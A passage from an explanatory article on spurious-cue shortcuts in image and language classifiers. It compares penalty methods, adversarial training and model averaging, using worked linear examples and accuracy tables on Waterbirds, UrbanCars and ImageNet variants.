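|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 97.6% | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
| Background only | 96.0% | 91.8% | 69.1% | 39.5% |
| Object only | 95.7% | 64.3% | 95.2% | 40.8% |
| Both | 91.6% | 80.7% | 88.0% | 75.2% |

Penalizing reliance on the background alone lowered accuracy by 17 points on images with an unusual object, and penalizing reliance on the object alone lowered it by 18 points on images with an unusual background. But both penalties improved accuracy on images where the object and the background were both unusual.

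Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, explains this pattern with a simple linear model. Each cue has a strength, and a penalty that works perfectly reduces a cue's strength to zero. The model is right about an image if

strength of the proper cue + strengths of the cues pointing the right way − strengths of the cues pointing the wrong way > 0

Suppose the car has a strength of 3, the background 4 and the object 2. If only the background is unusual, the total is 3 + 2 − 4 = 1, and the model is right. Removing its reliance on the object leaves 3 − 4 = −1, and the model is wrong, because the object had been offsetting the background. If both are unusual, the same change raises the total from −3 to −1, but the model is still wrong. Alavi proves that in this model, penalizing more cues never lowers accuracy on the worst group, though it can lower accuracy on others. Sometimes a developer can get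 every group right by removing only some of the shortcuts. Here, removing only the background leaves a total of at least 3 − 2 = 1, so the model is right about every group.

Tests on bird photographs fit this account. Alavi pasted the birds onto land or water backgrounds and added a watermark to some images. Making the background uninformative lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading, but raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%. Making both cues uninformative raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%.

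Methods that infer which cue to penalize can easily penalize the wrong one. Just Train Twice trains a network briefly, then trains a second one with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong. On UrbanCars, networks learned the background first and the object soon after. When Li and colleagues stopped the first network after one pass through the data, the second relied less on the background and more on the object than an ordinary network did. Stopping it after two passes had the opposite effect.

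Li and colleagues also looked for the problem in ImageNet, where many training photographs of cartons carry a Chinese watermark. Adding a watermark to the test images lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. Training on images with altered textures made the network less dependent on texture, but adding a watermark then raised its accuracy on cartons by 36 points, compared with 30 for the standard network. This is weaker evidence than the results for cars, because the standard test set has only 50 images of cartons and the difference is three images.

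A developer who tests only for the penalized cue will miss such a shift. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* criticizes the usual evaluations of these methods for this reason, and adds that it is still unclear how to remove shortcuts from models pretrained on large general datasets and then adapted to a narrower task.

### Why adversarial training can favor the background

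Adversarial training can shift reliance in this way without anyone choosing a cue to penalize. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, explain this with a linear model. The most an attacker can change the model's prediction is

size of the attack × size of the model's weights

where the way to measure the weights depends on the kind of attack. Suppose that in training both an animal's shape and the background equal the answer exactly. The attacker can change the two cues by a total distance of ε, measured as the length of a straight line. If the model gives the shape a weight of 1 and ignores the background, the attacker can move its prediction by ε. If it gives each a weight of 0.5, the attacker can move it by only √(0.5² + 0.5²) × ε, or about 0.71ε. Adversarial training therefore favors using the background,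 although the shape alone was enough.

If the attacker can change every cue by up to ε at once, splitting the weight equally doesn't reduce the attack's effect, because the attacker can still move the prediction by (0.5 + 0.5) × ε = ε. Relying on the background alone does reduce it if the background's values are larger. For example, if they are three times the answer, a weight of 1/3 is enough, and the attacker can move the prediction by only ε/3.

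Moayeri and colleagues found that, across five benchmarks, 20 adversarially trained image classifiers consistently relied more on backgrounds and other spurious features than ordinary classifiers did. The effect was stronger when training limited the total distance an attack could move an image. So a penalty that spreads a model's reliance over more cues can make it less reliable in new settings, because some of the added cues are unstable.

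### Where penalties help the worst-off groups

Penalties are most justified when developers know which cues are harmful and can deal with all of them. Alavi compared several methods by their accuracy on the worst group in each dataset. One of them, PEEL, replaces backgrounds and objects in the training images so that they no longer predict the label.

| Method | Waterbirds (land or water birds) | UrbanCars | CelebA (blond hair) |
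|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.1% | 20.0% | 44.8% |
| Just Train Twice | 80.6% | 71.2% | 49.8% |
| ShortcutProbe | 85.6% | 88.5% | 82.4% |
| GroupDRO | 86.3% | 80.5% | 87.6% |
| PEEL with exact edits | 94.0% | 94.1% | Not available |

These gains are large, and some far exceed the losses described above. On UrbanCars, accuracy on the worst group rose from one in five to more than nine in ten. The researchers could make exact edits because they had assembled the pictures from separate parts. With edits made by an image generator, PEEL reached only 80.0% on Waterbirds and 72.0% on UrbanCars, largely because many of the edits failed to change the background.

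The methods sometimes did worse than ordinary training. On the harder version of Spawrious, another set of images with misleading backgrounds, ordinary training scored 34.1% on the worst group, compared with 32.7% for ShortcutProbe and 26.6% for Just Train Twice.

Mistaken edits are another risk. Alavi deliberately included some in which the bird had changed but the label had not. When Alavi penalized only the background, making 5% of the edits wrong in this way cut accuracy on the worst group from 93.4% to 63.4%. The bird was no longer a fully reliable cue, so training favored the watermark more.

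The gains can also come with a large loss of accuracy on familiar data. In another test, networks sorted photographs of cats and dogs carrying four artificial marks that usually matched the label. Ordinary training reached 99.2% accuracy on familiar images and 0% on the worst group. With all four marks made uninformative, accuracy on the worst group rose to 70.9%. But a network can't get far above 73% from the animals alone in this dataset, so the penalty would lower accuracy wherever the marks were sure to keep predicting the label.

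The gains were smaller for language. Alavi trained models on MNLI and tested them on HANS, a set of sentence pairs used to detect reliance on word overlap. Accuracy was 59.0% after ordinary training and 64.7% after training on 12 kinds of rewritten sentences. Methods that tried to select the most useful rewrites scored between 62.3% and 62.8%, so covering many cues worked at least as well as trying to identify the harmful ones.

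### Spreading reliance over many imperfect cues

If developers don't know which cues will fail, an alternative is to let a model use many of them, so that no single failure decides the answer. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, illustrate this with two models that classify dogs, cows and camels. Both use the animal's shape, but one also uses the background and the other the fur. In training, cows stand on grass and camels have brown fur. The models then see a brown dog on grass:

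| Model | Dog | Cow | Camel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses shape and background | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Uses shape and fur | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Average of the two | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Both models are wrong, but their average is right, because the misleading cues point to different animals while the shape always points to the dog.

The advantage grows with the number of cues. Suppose a model uses two stable cues and three unstable ones, each with one vote. In a new setting, each unstable cue independently points to each of the two wrong animals 30% of the time. A wrong animal outvotes the stable cues only if all three unstable ones point to it, which happens in 2 × 0.3³, or 5.4%, of cases. Combining two such models with different cues gives four stable cues and six unstable ones. A wrong animal now wins outright only if it gets all six unstable votes, or five with the sixth going to the other wrong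 animal. That happens in 14 × 0.3⁶, or about 1%, of cases. Ties add errors to both figures, but the combined model still makes far fewer.

Lin and colleagues found the same effect in a practical method that averages the weights of a pretrained image model, CLIP, with those of a copy trained further on ImageNet. Across five altered or unusual versions of ImageNet, mean accuracy was 58.1% for the original, 53.8% for the copy and 63.0% for the averaged model. The averaged model correctly classified many images that both of the others got wrong. However, the original and the copy probably differed in their stable cues as well, so the gain doesn't come from unstable cues alone.

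Averaging works poorly if one model is much more confident than the other. If the scores of the model that uses the background were three times as large, the average would be 0.8 for dog and 0.9 for cow. Retrained models are often overconfident on unfamiliar images. When Lin and colleagues trained the copy in a way that limits overconfidence, the averaged model's accuracy rose from 63.0% to 64.9%.

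It is less clear what happens when one model learns several shortcuts of different strengths. *MiMu* (2025), a study of shortcuts in transformers, suggests that weak shortcuts may reduce reliance on strong ones, but leaves studying this interaction to future work.

The benefit of diversification also depends on the cues failing separately. Adversarial training spreads a model's reliance too, but it can do so by adding weight to the background, which may all change at once in a new setting. Lin and colleagues' experiment with handwritten digits shows the limits of relying on many imperfect cues. Each image had 32 colored patches that matched the digit perfectly in training. When each patch had a 70% chance of being unreliable in testing, two networks scored 71.1% and 71.8%, and their combination scored 78.6%. At 90%, the combination scored only 29.3%, although the digit's shape was still there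 and would have been enough to classify nearly every image.
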